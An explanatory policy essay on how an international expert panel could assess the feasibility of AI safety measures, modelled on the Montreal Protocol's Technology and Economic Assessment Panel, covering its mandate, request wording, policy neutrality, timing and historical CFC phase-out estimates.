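# How an international panel could judge whether AI safety measures are feasible, using the ozone treaty's experience

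## The ozone treaty's expert panels and the AI measures under discussion

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which states phased out chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Each time governments considered a cut, they needed to know whether the factories, farms, hospitals and fire services that used a chemical could manage without it, by what date and at what cost. The people who knew most about this often worked for the companies that made or used the chemicals. Governments therefore set up standing expert panels that included people from industry, and these panels still advise them.

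Governments discussing international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar difficulty. A developer, meaning a company or other body that trains AI models, usually knows better than any ministry whether a proposed safety measure will work and how long it will take to build. The developer also has to pay for the measure, which gives it a reason to offer pessimistic estimates. No international panel is known to have the task of checking such claims about AI, so any lessons from the ozone treaty are inferred from a different industry.

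### The chemicals and the treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays, formed the bubbles in plastic foam and cleaned electronic parts. They do not burn, are barely toxic, and are stable enough to drift up to the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Halons, related chemicals that contain bromine, put out fires in places where water would do damage or weigh too much, such as computer rooms and aircraft. Farmers injected methyl bromide, a poisonous gas, into soil to kill worms, weeds and fungi before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and exporters used it to fumigate grain and timber.

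CFCs had such different uses that nobody could say in general whether the world could do without them. A hairspray maker could change the propellant or sell a pump bottle, but a maker of asthma inhalers needed a new propellant that patients could safely breathe, and then had to get medical approval again for the reformulated drug.

States signed the treaty on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989 (Du Toit, 2023, *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*). The states bound by it are called Parties, and the chemicals it limits are called controlled substances. The first obligations were modest. Industrialised countries had to hold their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them to 20 per cent below those levels from mid-1993 and 50 per cent below from mid-1998. For halons, they accepted only a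 freeze from 1992.

"Consumption" here means production plus imports minus exports, which a government can calculate from factory and customs records without counting refrigerators. The limits apply to a total weighted by how much each chemical harms ozone, with CFC-11, a common refrigerant and foaming agent, set at 1 and the strongest halon at 10. The *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) also has articles on trade with states outside the treaty, licensing, data reporting and the special situation of developing countries, which received extra time to meet the limits.

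A 50 per cent cut in CFCs would not have stopped the damage, and the Parties soon went further. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000. In 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996, set a 1994 end date for halon production and put methyl bromide under control for the first time. Both agreements allowed for exemptions. Within five years, governments had moved from a planned halving of CFCs to a near-total phase-out, partly because the science had become more alarming and partly because substitutes had appeared faster than many in industry had expected.

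Article 6 of the treaty sets out a procedure for this kind of revision, which the Ozone Secretariat reproduces in *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, a guide for new delegates and panel members. Beginning in 1990, and at least every four years after that, the Parties must assess the treaty's controls using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of qualified experts, who report within a year of being convened.

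The Article 6 assessments matter partly because the Parties may use them to decide on further cuts, including their size and timing, under Article 2(9) of the treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. The Secretariat must circulate any such proposal at least six months before the meeting that will vote on it, and the Parties must make every effort to reach consensus. Once adopted, the adjustment binds all the Parties without new ratification by national parliaments. An expert finding that industry can do without a chemical earlier than planned can therefore become law fairly quickly, which gives a company with a stake in the date good reason to care who sits on the panel.

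### The three panels

The UN Environment Programme started the first assessments in 1988, before the treaty was in force. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Assessment Panels* (2004), the Parties approved four panels at their first meeting in 1989, for science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The technology and economics panels merged shortly after the second meeting, in 1990.

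The ozone treaty now has three expert panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel, which draws on hundreds of scientists, studies the state of the ozone layer and the chemistry of the atmosphere. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss affects human health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (the technology panel) studies substitutes, alternative technologies, emissions and costs. The technology panel matters most for AI because it assesses claims that something "cannot be done in time".

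The technology panel has about 18 to 22 members. Two or three of them chair it. Most of the others chair its options committees, the standing groups that each cover one field of use, and a few senior experts fill gaps in knowledge. There are now five options committees:

- flexible and rigid foams
- fire suppression
- methyl bromide
- medical uses and chemicals
- refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps

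Each committee should have about 20 members, for a total of a little over a hundred, with about half from developing countries. Except for the one on methyl bromide, each committee covers a use of the chemicals rather than a particular chemical. This seems sensible, because someone who has spent a career designing fire systems for aircraft can judge what might replace a halon there but has little to offer on foam. The number of committees has changed over time, and there were six in 2004.

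The technology panel can appoint a temporary body for a question that no committee covers, often a task force of its own members and outsiders. Such a body normally lasts no more than a year, and only the Parties can extend it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP)* page lists, for example, a 2024 task force report on managing refrigerants over their whole life and a May 2026 report estimating how much money the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to comply, will need for 2027 to 2029.

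Members serve without pay. They draft chapters, build models, answer delegates' questions and review one another's work alongside their ordinary jobs, so somebody else, often an employer, in effect pays for their time. The calendar is also tight. The yearly progress report normally comes out in May or June, a working group of the Parties discusses it in June or July, and the Parties make their decisions towards the end of the year. Between the large assessments, the panel also answers specific requests from the Parties and reviews their applications for exemptions.

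A yearly cycle suited chemicals that took years to replace. It looks slow for AI, where the best available model can be outdated within months, so an AI panel would probably need a way to correct its estimates between full reports.

### Three kinds of AI measure

A *safeguard* is a measure that makes an AI model harder to misuse or steal, or less likely to cause harm by itself. One example is a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus.

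A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this carries systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission.

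An *evaluation requirement* is a duty to have a model tested for dangerous abilities or behaviour before or after release. For example, a government might forbid a developer from releasing a model until outside testers have checked whether it can break into a computer network without human help.

One law can combine all three measures. A threshold can determine which developers have duties, and those duties can include safeguards and evaluations. But the obstacles to feasibility differ for each measure. It is uncertain whether anyone knows how to build a safeguard that holds up. For an evaluation, it may be hard to find enough competent testers or to give them access to the model. Writing down a threshold takes no engineering, but it is hard to count the computation and to check a count that the developer supplies.

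### Why feasibility has become an international question

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed an AI safety summit in Barbados by calling for a multilateral framework to manage the risks of AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop it within a year and to set up credible, independent oversight. The UN News Service report in allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), describes a milder request for states to "begin discussions". It adds that his proposed framework would include shared safety measures, common testing methods, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help so that every country can apply the rules. The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation meant agreeing on common baselines for the most advanced systems and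 common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

A Secretary-General cannot oblige states to do any of this, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will be in office for most of that year. His list includes safeguards and evaluations but not compute thresholds. However, a common baseline for "frontier" systems would need a rule for deciding which systems count, and training computation is an obvious candidate.

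Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, a smaller group had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration agreed at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration stayed open to new signatories, and by the Barbados summit Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when Stanciuc (2026) reported on the meeting in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in it. Stanciuc also noted that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak.

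The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits its signatories jointly to strict compliance with safety standards, with oversight by national authorities and independent third-party evaluation. The paragraph on developers' own commitments is more qualified. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". No one is assigned to decide when testing is appropriate, so for now the developer decides. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", which presumably excludes models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and run.

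The declaration sets no date by which a developer must have done any of these things. That may be why it has produced no public dispute over feasibility, since a company has little reason to call a duty impossible while it can still decide when the duty applies. A dispute is likely to start when negotiators replace "where appropriate" with a deadline and a number. It would matter even more if access to markets depended on accepting the Call's principles, as Macron told the Barbados summit it should. The ozone treaty similarly restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave reluctant governments a strong reason to join.

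### Danger, effect and feasibility

People who argue over a safety measure are often arguing at once about whether there is a danger, whether the measure would reduce it, and whether anyone can carry the measure out.

The ozone panels kept these questions fairly separate. Atmospheric scientists established the danger. They could also calculate the effect of a cut in production, because CFCs that are never made can't reach the stratosphere. The technology panel could therefore concentrate on whether users could do without them.

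The UN's scientific panel on AI examines the technology's dangers and warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The effect of a safety measure is much harder to establish for AI than it was for CFCs. A developer can install a filter in a week and find the week after that users get around it, so a measure can be feasible without being effective.

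A proposal from the Barbados summit shows how the three can differ. Prime Minister Mia Mottley was asked about the danger of an AI agent, a model that acts on its own, hacking a Barbadian bank. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency. The switch might help if the agent was working for a customer in Barbados. If the attack came from abroad, cutting off Barbados would not stop it and could deprive the bank's defenders of their own AI tools. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could probably block a country's customers quickly, though some would get around the block by connecting through another country. The switch would not work on a model that people have already downloaded, because they can run it without connecting to the developer.

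A developer that rejects such a switch as unworkable may doubt that the attack is likely, think that the switch would not stop it, or be unable to build one by the proposed date. Only the last objection concerns the kind of feasibility that the technology panel deals with, so a government that wants an expert answer has to find out which of the three the developer means.

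## Writing the panel's mandate

Once a government knows that a developer's objection is really about feasibility, it needs an expert body to send the question to. That body needs rules on which questions it takes and how it answers them. The ozone treaty's technology panel works under terms of reference that the Parties first adopted in 1989 and last revised in 2012.

### Who may ask

Apart from the regular assessments under Article 6, the technology panel works on what the Parties request at their yearly meetings. Under its terms of reference, quoted in the Ozone Secretariat's primer, it gives recommendations only "when specifically requested". A chemical company cannot commission a finding, but it can send the panel information, and the experts will hear from the company in person if they think that necessary.

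A single government has somewhat more power. Its delegates can question the experts at meetings. It can also report a new chemical that it believes could damage the ozone layer and is likely to go into substantial production. The scientific panel then assesses the harm, and the technology panel looks at how widely people use the chemical and what could replace it. But to get a full study of a contested subject, a government has to persuade the other governments to request one.

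This makes it hard for one country to turn the panel against another, but it also leaves gaps. In July 2025 the options committee on methyl bromide told delegates that it had the expertise to advise on nitrous oxide, which depletes ozone, but no mandate to do so, because the treaty does not control that gas. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, reported this in its *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025). An AI panel would probably face such gaps more often. If its mandate covered only models above a compute threshold, it could not advise on a smaller model with the same dangerous ability.

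A few countries host nearly all the leading AI developers. If every government had to agree to each question, one of those countries could block any question that might embarrass its companies. But the panel might spend its time on questions written to hurt a rival's companies if any government could submit one alone. As a compromise, the panel could accept a question once, say, ten governments from at least three regions support it. This rule is a guess at what would work, and the ozone terms of reference contain nothing similar.

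### How governments word a request

Delegates can spend days on a mandate's wording. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes how they negotiated from Monday to Friday over what to ask the task force that estimates the Multilateral Fund's needs. The task force had already produced a first estimate. The United States complained that the task force was "costing out scenarios that are maximalist", and Norway and the UK wanted to discuss the assumptions behind the figures.

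In the end the delegates asked the task force how its estimate would change under different assumptions, such as how quickly countries carry out their plans to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. This is a sensible way for governments to contest a number they dislike, because the experts still do the calculation.

They also told the task force to draw on the cost-effectiveness of projects over the previous six years. Several donor countries had been pressing for historical data, and Australia and the United States had argued that the last round of funding far exceeded what developing countries needed. So governments can influence an estimate by setting the method, even if they never alter the result. An AI panel should probably print any government-imposed assumptions next to its estimate.

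It helps to have the experts in the room while delegates draft the mandate. In 2025 Cuba proposed a study of the waste refrigerants that have piled up around the world. The panel replied that it would need more data from the Parties to assess each country's facilities for destroying them. After several rounds of talks, delegates narrowed the request to a list of existing facilities that accept used refrigerants from other countries, with the conditions for sending them there. An AI panel could save months if its members could tell delegates during drafting that nobody has the data needed to answer a question.

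Delegates disagreed that same week over whether funding scenarios should mention specific technologies, such as "natural refrigerants". Naming one developer's product in a question to an AI panel would cause worse trouble, because the answer could affect that company's sales. It would be safer to describe what the safeguard must achieve and let the experts list ways to achieve it.

### Keeping policy with governments

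Under its terms of reference, the technology panel presents information relevant to policy but does not evaluate policy issues, recommend policy, or judge the "merit or success of national plans, strategies, or regulations". For example, the panel could report that aircraft makers can replace a halon by a certain year, but could not recommend that governments ban it in that year.

The experts come close to a recommendation by saying that the Parties "may wish to consider" an option. They used this phrase when Canada submitted information on a method of destroying unwanted chemicals with very hot steam, which the committee on medical uses and chemicals found technically similar to methods the Parties had already approved. Canada then drafted a decision to approve the method, and the Parties adopted it in November 2026, as the Ozone Secretariat reported. At the same meeting, the Parties set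 the Multilateral Fund's budget at $695 million. The task force had supplied estimates for the talks, but the Parties settled the amount through political negotiation.

The boundary is sometimes less clear. In July 2026 the panel warned that broad rules on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorine compounds, could make substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals harder to get, and it called for countries to align their rules more closely. When delegates from the European Union, which is preparing PFAS restrictions, questioned the panel, it answered that it was always "policy neutral". The warning about substitutes seems to be a technical finding, but the call for alignment is harder to describe as one.

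An AI panel would face the same temptation. If it assessed whether developers can give outside testers full access to a model, it might find that privacy or export laws prevent this. The panel should be able to say which law makes such access impossible and how much changing it would speed things up, but governments should decide whether to change it.

The ban on judging national rules could discourage an AI panel from studying countries that already require a safety test, even though their experience is some of the best evidence that developers can carry the test out. The panel could still use the facts, such as how many developers complied, how long they took and what they paid, so long as it did not grade the law itself.

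### Who may change the text

The technology panel and its committees write their reports by consensus, and the reports must reflect minority views. When an options committee finishes a report, the technology panel reviews it and can attach comments, but must forward it to the Parties unmodified except for editorial or factual corrections that the committee's chairs have agreed to. Observers may not attend the meetings, and only members and people they designate see drafts. Anyone may comment on a finished report, and the committee's chairs must respond.

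Governments therefore word the question and later decide what to do about the answer, but they don't edit the answer in between.

*The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Parson, 2002) compares the ozone technology panel with Working Group 3 of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Working Group 3, which studies how to cut greenhouse gas emissions, organised its chapters around broad issues, and its authors came mostly from universities, research institutes, governments and non-governmental organisations. Government representatives then negotiated the summary for policymakers line by line. The ozone panel, by contrast, had separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols, and each examined particular technologies in particular uses.

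Parson found the climate panel's work on emission cuts "broad, diffuse, and technically uneven", and of little practical use to policymakers. The ozone panel made a large number of specific judgments that policymakers rarely disputed. It often found that users could cut ozone-depleting chemicals faster than people had believed, and these findings usually proved right or slightly cautious.

It is hard to know how much of the difference came from line-by-line approval, because Parson was comparing two cases, up to about 2001, that differed in several ways. He gives more weight to the fact that companies using CFCs faced legally binding cuts and needed help to meet them. Most companies that emitted carbon dioxide at the time paid nothing for it, so industry experts would have had little reason to take part even if governments had stopped editing the climate summaries. The broad chapters seem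 a more likely cause, because a chapter on an entire economy's emissions can't help a steelmaker choose what to install.

There is also a decent case for letting governments approve the text. Parson grants that the climate process has "legitimate aims", including transparency and democratic accountability. Oweke (2026), in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, argues that experts who work in complete isolation from governments can produce findings that policymakers ignore. He points out that in the climate panel and its counterpart for biodiversity, governments help to choose the questions and approve the summaries, while the experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence. Ministers will also find it awkward to dispute text at the next negotiation if their own officials approved it.

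That argument is weaker for feasibility estimates. If half the experts think developers need one year to introduce a safeguard and the other half think three, diplomats might settle on two, which no expert believes. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so line-by-line approval would also give a veto to the two governments whose companies have the most at stake. An AI panel could get much of the benefit of such approval by letting governments comment on a draft and publishing the experts' replies. It should keep the ozone rule on minority views, because a government planning a deadline needs to know why some experts said three years.

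### What the UN panel on AI may do

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose their conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

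Under the resolution, the panel assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It produces one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", and it can add shorter briefs on particular themes. It may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Its chairs report to the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. Military AI is outside its remit. The resolution has no procedure for governments, alone or together, to put a question to the panel and get an answer.

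The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July. The United Nations (2026) presented it as groundwork for a first comprehensive report in 2027. The preliminary report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights, child safety and governance. Much of it concerns what AI can do, who benefits and who is at risk.

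A few of the panel's findings bear on feasibility. It concluded that methods for evaluating AI are underdeveloped and that the institutions needed for independent assessments "remain embryonic". It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A negotiator could reasonably infer that there would be too few testers for a worldwide evaluation requirement. But the panel had not been asked to estimate, and did not estimate, how many testers such a rule would need or when they could be ready.

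The members also agreed on the text more loosely than the ozone experts do. The report represents their "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. That's practical for 40 people covering such a wide subject, but it would be awkward for a feasibility estimate, because a reader could not tell whether a member disagreed with the date or with something else in the report.

Oweke explains some of these choices. Before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, he negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted a modest way for governments to guide the panel's administration and governance, and more say in choosing its members. Richer countries firmly opposed anything that might let governments influence the panel. Nearly everyone wanted to protect it from big technology companies, although by Oweke's count four of its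 40 members work mainly for such firms in the United States. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so they passed a vague resolution that does not explain how the panel should adopt any. Oweke's old bloc lost the argument over government involvement, which may have biased his account, but he is right that the resolution lacks these rules.

The International AI Safety Report is a separate project, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England. Its secretariat is at the UK's AI Security Institute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it brings and how to make it safer. The project's chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel. The UN, the EU, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and 29 national governments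 each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts kept full discretion over the content. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. That fits the ozone rule, but here too a government has no formal way to commission an answer.

### An existing body or a new one

The UN panel has some advantages for feasibility work, because it already exists, its members come from every region, and it could set up a working group immediately. It can do this work under its duty to be non-prescriptive, since the technology panel has worked under a similar rule for decades. The General Assembly may reconsider the UN panel's terms of reference during the session that opens in September 2027, and could then add a procedure for questions. It could start with the developing countries' earlier proposal for a link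 to governments.

A panel limited to existing research will often find nothing on the question it has been asked. A company's engineers may know how quickly it could add a safeguard to its systems but not have published it. A feasibility panel would need those engineers' help, whereas governments designed the UN panel to keep AI companies at a distance. The United States also objects to the UN panel. The Inquirer quotes a US representative as saying that her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, and reports that the administration had concerns about how the UN chose the members. It would be odd to rely on this panel for estimates about American companies if their own government does not accept it.

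For climate change, Parson proposed bodies outside the IPCC. They could be consultants to an intergovernmental body, publishing their own reports to protect their independence, or independent organisations sponsored jointly by several governments and international bodies. A higher-level group would choose which problems were ready for assessment, and he thought part of the IPCC could do this. Applied to AI, this would mean that the UN panel chooses subjects and a separate technical panel works on them.

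Parson favored going outside the climate panel partly because it was unlikely to change or suspend its settled procedures. This reason is weaker for AI, because the UN's AI panel has few procedures to change. The International AI Safety Report may be even more flexible, since its sponsors could ask for a chapter on feasibility without amending a UN resolution. But the sponsors have no common rules to apply the chapter's findings to.

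A separate panel seems the better choice once some group of states has agreed on binding duties. Those states would need its advice, and companies facing a deadline would have a reason to send good people. No such agreement exists yet. If governments want feasibility advice while they are still negotiating, a working group under the UN panel is probably the quickest option, though it would see little of what companies know.

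### How fast the panel must answer

The technology panel reports on progress every year and makes larger assessments every three to five years. Reviewing an exemption request takes most of a year, although there is an emergency route. The climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a full cycle, according to Oweke, and the biodiversity panel takes about three.

The UN panel's preliminary report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace continued, the length would grow three to eight times in a year and, even at the slower rate, more than a hundredfold over a four-year cycle. This extrapolation is not a forecast, but it shows that an estimate about AI testing could go out of date before an ozone-style panel had finished reviewing it.

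A yearly meeting schedule can cause trouble even in a slow-moving industry. In 2025 the UN's aviation body was due to discuss halon in aircraft cargo holds at its September assembly, but the Parties to the ozone treaty would not meet until November. Canada warned that a decision then would come too late. Australia proposed attaching an explanatory note to the report of the July meeting so that delegates would at least have something to show their aviation authorities.

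The Parties have also been slow to reorganise the technology panel itself. They asked it for options in 2023. In July 2025 the panel offered two for its largest committee, which covers medical uses and chemicals: split it in two, or keep it whole with formal subgroups and an extra chair. The Parties put off a decision that November, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), and returned to it the following July. The UK pointed out that discussions about the panel's organisation went back to the twenty-second meeting, in 2010.

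The pressure for this came mostly from workload. More than 150 unpaid experts now serve on the panel and its committees, well above the number implied by the guideline of 20 per committee. They have to cover HFCs as well as the older chemicals, and some struggle to find money for travel. The panel had asked its own committees whether they needed restructuring, and when the United States raised this, the panel admitted that their answers might be biased.

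In November 2026 the Parties agreed to restructure the committee on medical uses and chemicals and to hold some in-person technical meetings less often. The committees on methyl bromide and foams will normally report only every two years, unless the Parties need something sooner. That makes sense for subjects where less is changing. But the decision came three years after the request, and an AI panel that took that long to create a committee on a new kind of system would be too late to be of much use.

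An AI panel's mandate could therefore keep permanent committees to a minimum and let the panel appoint temporary groups without waiting for governments, as the technology panel can. Each estimate could carry an expiry date. The Parties no longer want regular reports on some subjects, such as methods of destroying chemicals, and the technology panel returns to these only if "new compelling information" appears. An AI panel's mandate could instead use this test to require the panel to reopen an estimate before it expires.

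Longer cycles, however, give outside scientists time to check drafts, and Oweke notes that the UN panel's short briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports. The experts who write a 90-day answer should label it provisional, and a government should be cautious about basing a permanent rule on it.

### A bad question and a better one

Suppose governments negotiating an evaluation requirement sent a panel this question:

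> Is it feasible to require adequate independent testing of advanced AI models before release, and should other countries follow the European Union's approach?

The panel could not give a useful answer because nobody has said which models count as advanced, what the tests should look for or when the duty would start. A developer could read "adequate" as a week of checks, and a campaigner could read it as a year of them. Answering the second half of the question would require policy advice and a verdict on one jurisdiction's rules, which ozone-style terms of reference would forbid.

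A better version might look like this, with numbers that are only examples:

> Consider AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP that developers plan to release in 2028. Could outside testers find out, before release, whether each model can break into a computer network without human help? Answer separately for test periods of two, six and twelve weeks. Assume that developers release fifteen such models that year and let the testers use each one on the developer's own servers. Estimate how many qualified testers this would take, how many there are now, and what the tests would cost developers and governments. List the assumptions that matter most, and give the reasons of any member who disagrees. Do not advise on whether testing should be compulsory. Report within 90 days, and reopen the estimate if compelling new information appears.

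The mandate includes three test periods because a government could otherwise steer the answer by asking about only one, choosing two weeks to get a "no" or twelve to get a "yes". The assumption of fifteen models could skew the answer in the same way, so the panel should also say how many models the available testers could handle.

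## Turning "feasible" into an estimate that can be checked

A panel can give a vague answer even to a precise question. If it replied that outside testing of AI models was "feasible with adequate resources", no government could base a deadline on that, and nobody could show that the panel had been wrong. The ozone experts were usually more specific, estimating how much of a chemical its users could give up, in which products and by when.

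In 1989, the first technology panel regarded a cut as technically feasible if users could switch to substitutes or other processes "without substantially affecting properties, performance and reliability of goods and services". The definition comes from the *Synthesis Report* (1989), in which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) combined the findings of the treaty's first four panels. A CFC-free refrigerator that broke down twice as often would have failed this test. The definition doesn't cover when a cut could be made or how much it would cost, which governments also need to know.

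### Six parts of an estimate

People can check an estimate later if it covers six things: what to do, in which use, by what date, at what cost, who has to do it, and on what assumptions. The ozone experts had no such list, but their 1989 finding on plastic foam, which took a quarter of the world's CFCs, contains almost everything on it:

- What to do: cut CFC consumption by 60 to 70 per cent, and then by at least 95 per cent.
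- In which use: making plastic foam.
- By what date: 1993 for the smaller cut and 1995 for the larger one.
- At what cost: little or nothing overall for flexible foam, such as the padding in car seats, but very uncertain for rigid insulating foam.
- Who has to do it: presumably the foam makers, with chemical companies supplying the substitutes.
- On what assumptions: mainly that new hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), relatives of CFCs that do much less damage to ozone, would become available.

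Leaving out one of these can reverse the answer. The claim "Foam makers can do without CFCs" was false for 1990 but, by the panel's estimate, nearly true for 1995. When an AI developer calls a safeguard infeasible, it may mean only that it can't build the safeguard by the proposed date or at a price it will pay.

### Two discouraging studies

In 1978 the US government banned CFCs as aerosol propellants and then had to decide whether to go further. According to Parson's article in Issues in Science and Technology, the Rand Corporation, a research institute, concluded in 1979 that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent at any price. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the maximum at 50 per cent. Both groups surveyed and interviewed companies, and a few industry experts took part in the Academy's study. Experts disagreed widely, but both studies supported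 the industry's position that cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous, and supporters of cuts didn't know enough about the technology to prove otherwise.

Rand's assumptions help to explain its low figure. According to Rabin's summary in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons*, the Rand report, which he dates to June 1980, found that technical standards based on existing technology would not affect car air conditioners or building insulation, two of the most important uses. That may have been true of what a factory could install the next year, but it was a poor guide to what engineers might develop in ten years if they had to.

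A percentage cut is hard to interpret unless the estimate also gives the level it starts from. Rand expected US production of CFCs to grow by 7 per cent a year and projected that emissions would more than double by 1990. A 25 per cent cut from a doubled level would still leave emissions 50 per cent higher than at the start of the forecast.

Rand's researchers published other figures over the next few years. Mooz and Quinn (1980), in *Flexible Urethane Foams and Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions*, thought that a substitute already on the market could cut emissions from flexible foam by about half. Mooz, Dole and colleagues (1982), in *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions*, examined about 100 methods across many products other than aerosols. They identified nine that companies could probably adopt without serious harm to the national economy, and that would cut emissions by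 about a third. Rand's estimates therefore included a quarter, a third and a half, and a lobbyist could have quoted whichever was most useful without mentioning that each covered different products and set a different limit on cost.

### The 1989 estimate, use by use

The 1989 technology panel had 110 experts from 22 countries. In July they estimated that the world could cut its use of the five controlled CFCs by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000, according to UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989). By November the wording had become "at least 95 per cent".

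The panel published enough detail to show roughly where this total came from. The table compares its 1989 findings with the fall in CFC use between 1986 and 1991. The next assessment reported that fall in UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991).

| Use | Share of world CFC consumption | What the panel found feasible in 1989 | Fall in use, 1986–1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
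| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 25% | CFC-free designs for many new products; 15–20 years to replace existing equipment | 7% |
| Foams | 25% | Cut of 60–70% by 1993 and at least 95% by 1995 | 35% |
| Solvents | About 16% | Complete phase-out by 2000 | 41% |
| Aerosols | No figure given | Phase-out with existing methods, except for some medical and minor products | 58% |

Refrigeration, foams and solvents together account for about 66 per cent of consumption. Aerosols, the sterilising of medical equipment and various small uses make up the rest.

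Suppose that world consumption starts at 100 units and has to fall to 5. Foams would still use 1.25 units after a 95 per cent cut, and solvents would use none. Even if aerosols and everything else fell to zero, at most 3.75 units would be left for refrigeration, which started at 25. Refrigeration would therefore need a cut of at least 85 per cent within 11 years, although its equipment could take up to 20 years to replace.

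Recycling closed much of that gap. The panel assumed that in 2000 service companies would recover and reuse 60 per cent of the CFCs in existing cooling equipment. The treaty counts only newly made chemicals as consumption, so an old refrigerator running on recycled CFCs would add nothing to the total. The panel expected the remaining demand, mostly from old car air conditioners, to disappear within another five to ten years.

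Differences in coverage explain little of the gap between Rand's 25 per cent and the 1989 figure of 95 per cent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the United States had already given up CFCs in most sprays, the easiest use to replace, whereas the 1989 figure covered the whole world and included aerosols. But even if all 5 remaining units were in refrigeration, foams and solvents, these three uses would have to fall from 66 units to 5, a cut of 92 per cent.

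The estimate held only if HCFCs and HFCs that were still in testing proved environmentally acceptable and reached the market. In July the experts expected the final toxicity results to take at least two more years, and by November they expected at least three. Several chemical companies had already begun building factories for the new substances because the early results looked good.

The panel also estimated how much depended on these chemicals. By 2000, HCFCs might replace up to 30 per cent of the CFC market and HFCs another 10 per cent. Changes in products and processes, such as cleaning circuit boards with water, would replace the other 60 per cent. A government could see from this that a bad toxicity result would cause serious trouble for makers of insulating foam but much less for electronics companies. If an AI panel's estimate relied on a safeguard that had worked only in laboratory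 trials, the panel could show in the same way how much of the estimate would still hold if the safeguard failed.

### From 2000 to 1996

Two years later, a larger panel of more than 240 experts from 38 countries found that developed countries could phase out virtually all CFCs and halons by 1995 to 1997. Its co-chair, Stephen Andersen of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told a Senate subcommittee that they could do it "by 1997 or earlier", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ozone-Depleting Chemicals Down 40%, U.N. Study Says*. World CFC consumption was already 40 per cent below its 1986 level.

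| Expert estimate for CFCs | Next treaty limit for industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| 1979–80: US use can fall by at most 25% (Rand) or 50% (Academy) | 1987: cut of 50% by mid-1998 |
| 1989: world use can fall by at least 95% by 2000 | 1990: cut of 50% by 1995 and 85% by 1997; phase-out by 2000 |
| 1991: developed countries can phase out virtually all use by 1995–97 | 1992: phase-out by 1996 |

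The panel admitted in 1991 that its earlier estimate had been too cautious, mostly because companies and consumers had moved faster than it expected. But the change of date overstates the improvement, because the 1989 estimate covered the whole world and the 1991 estimate covered only developed countries, which used about four-fifths of the controlled chemicals.

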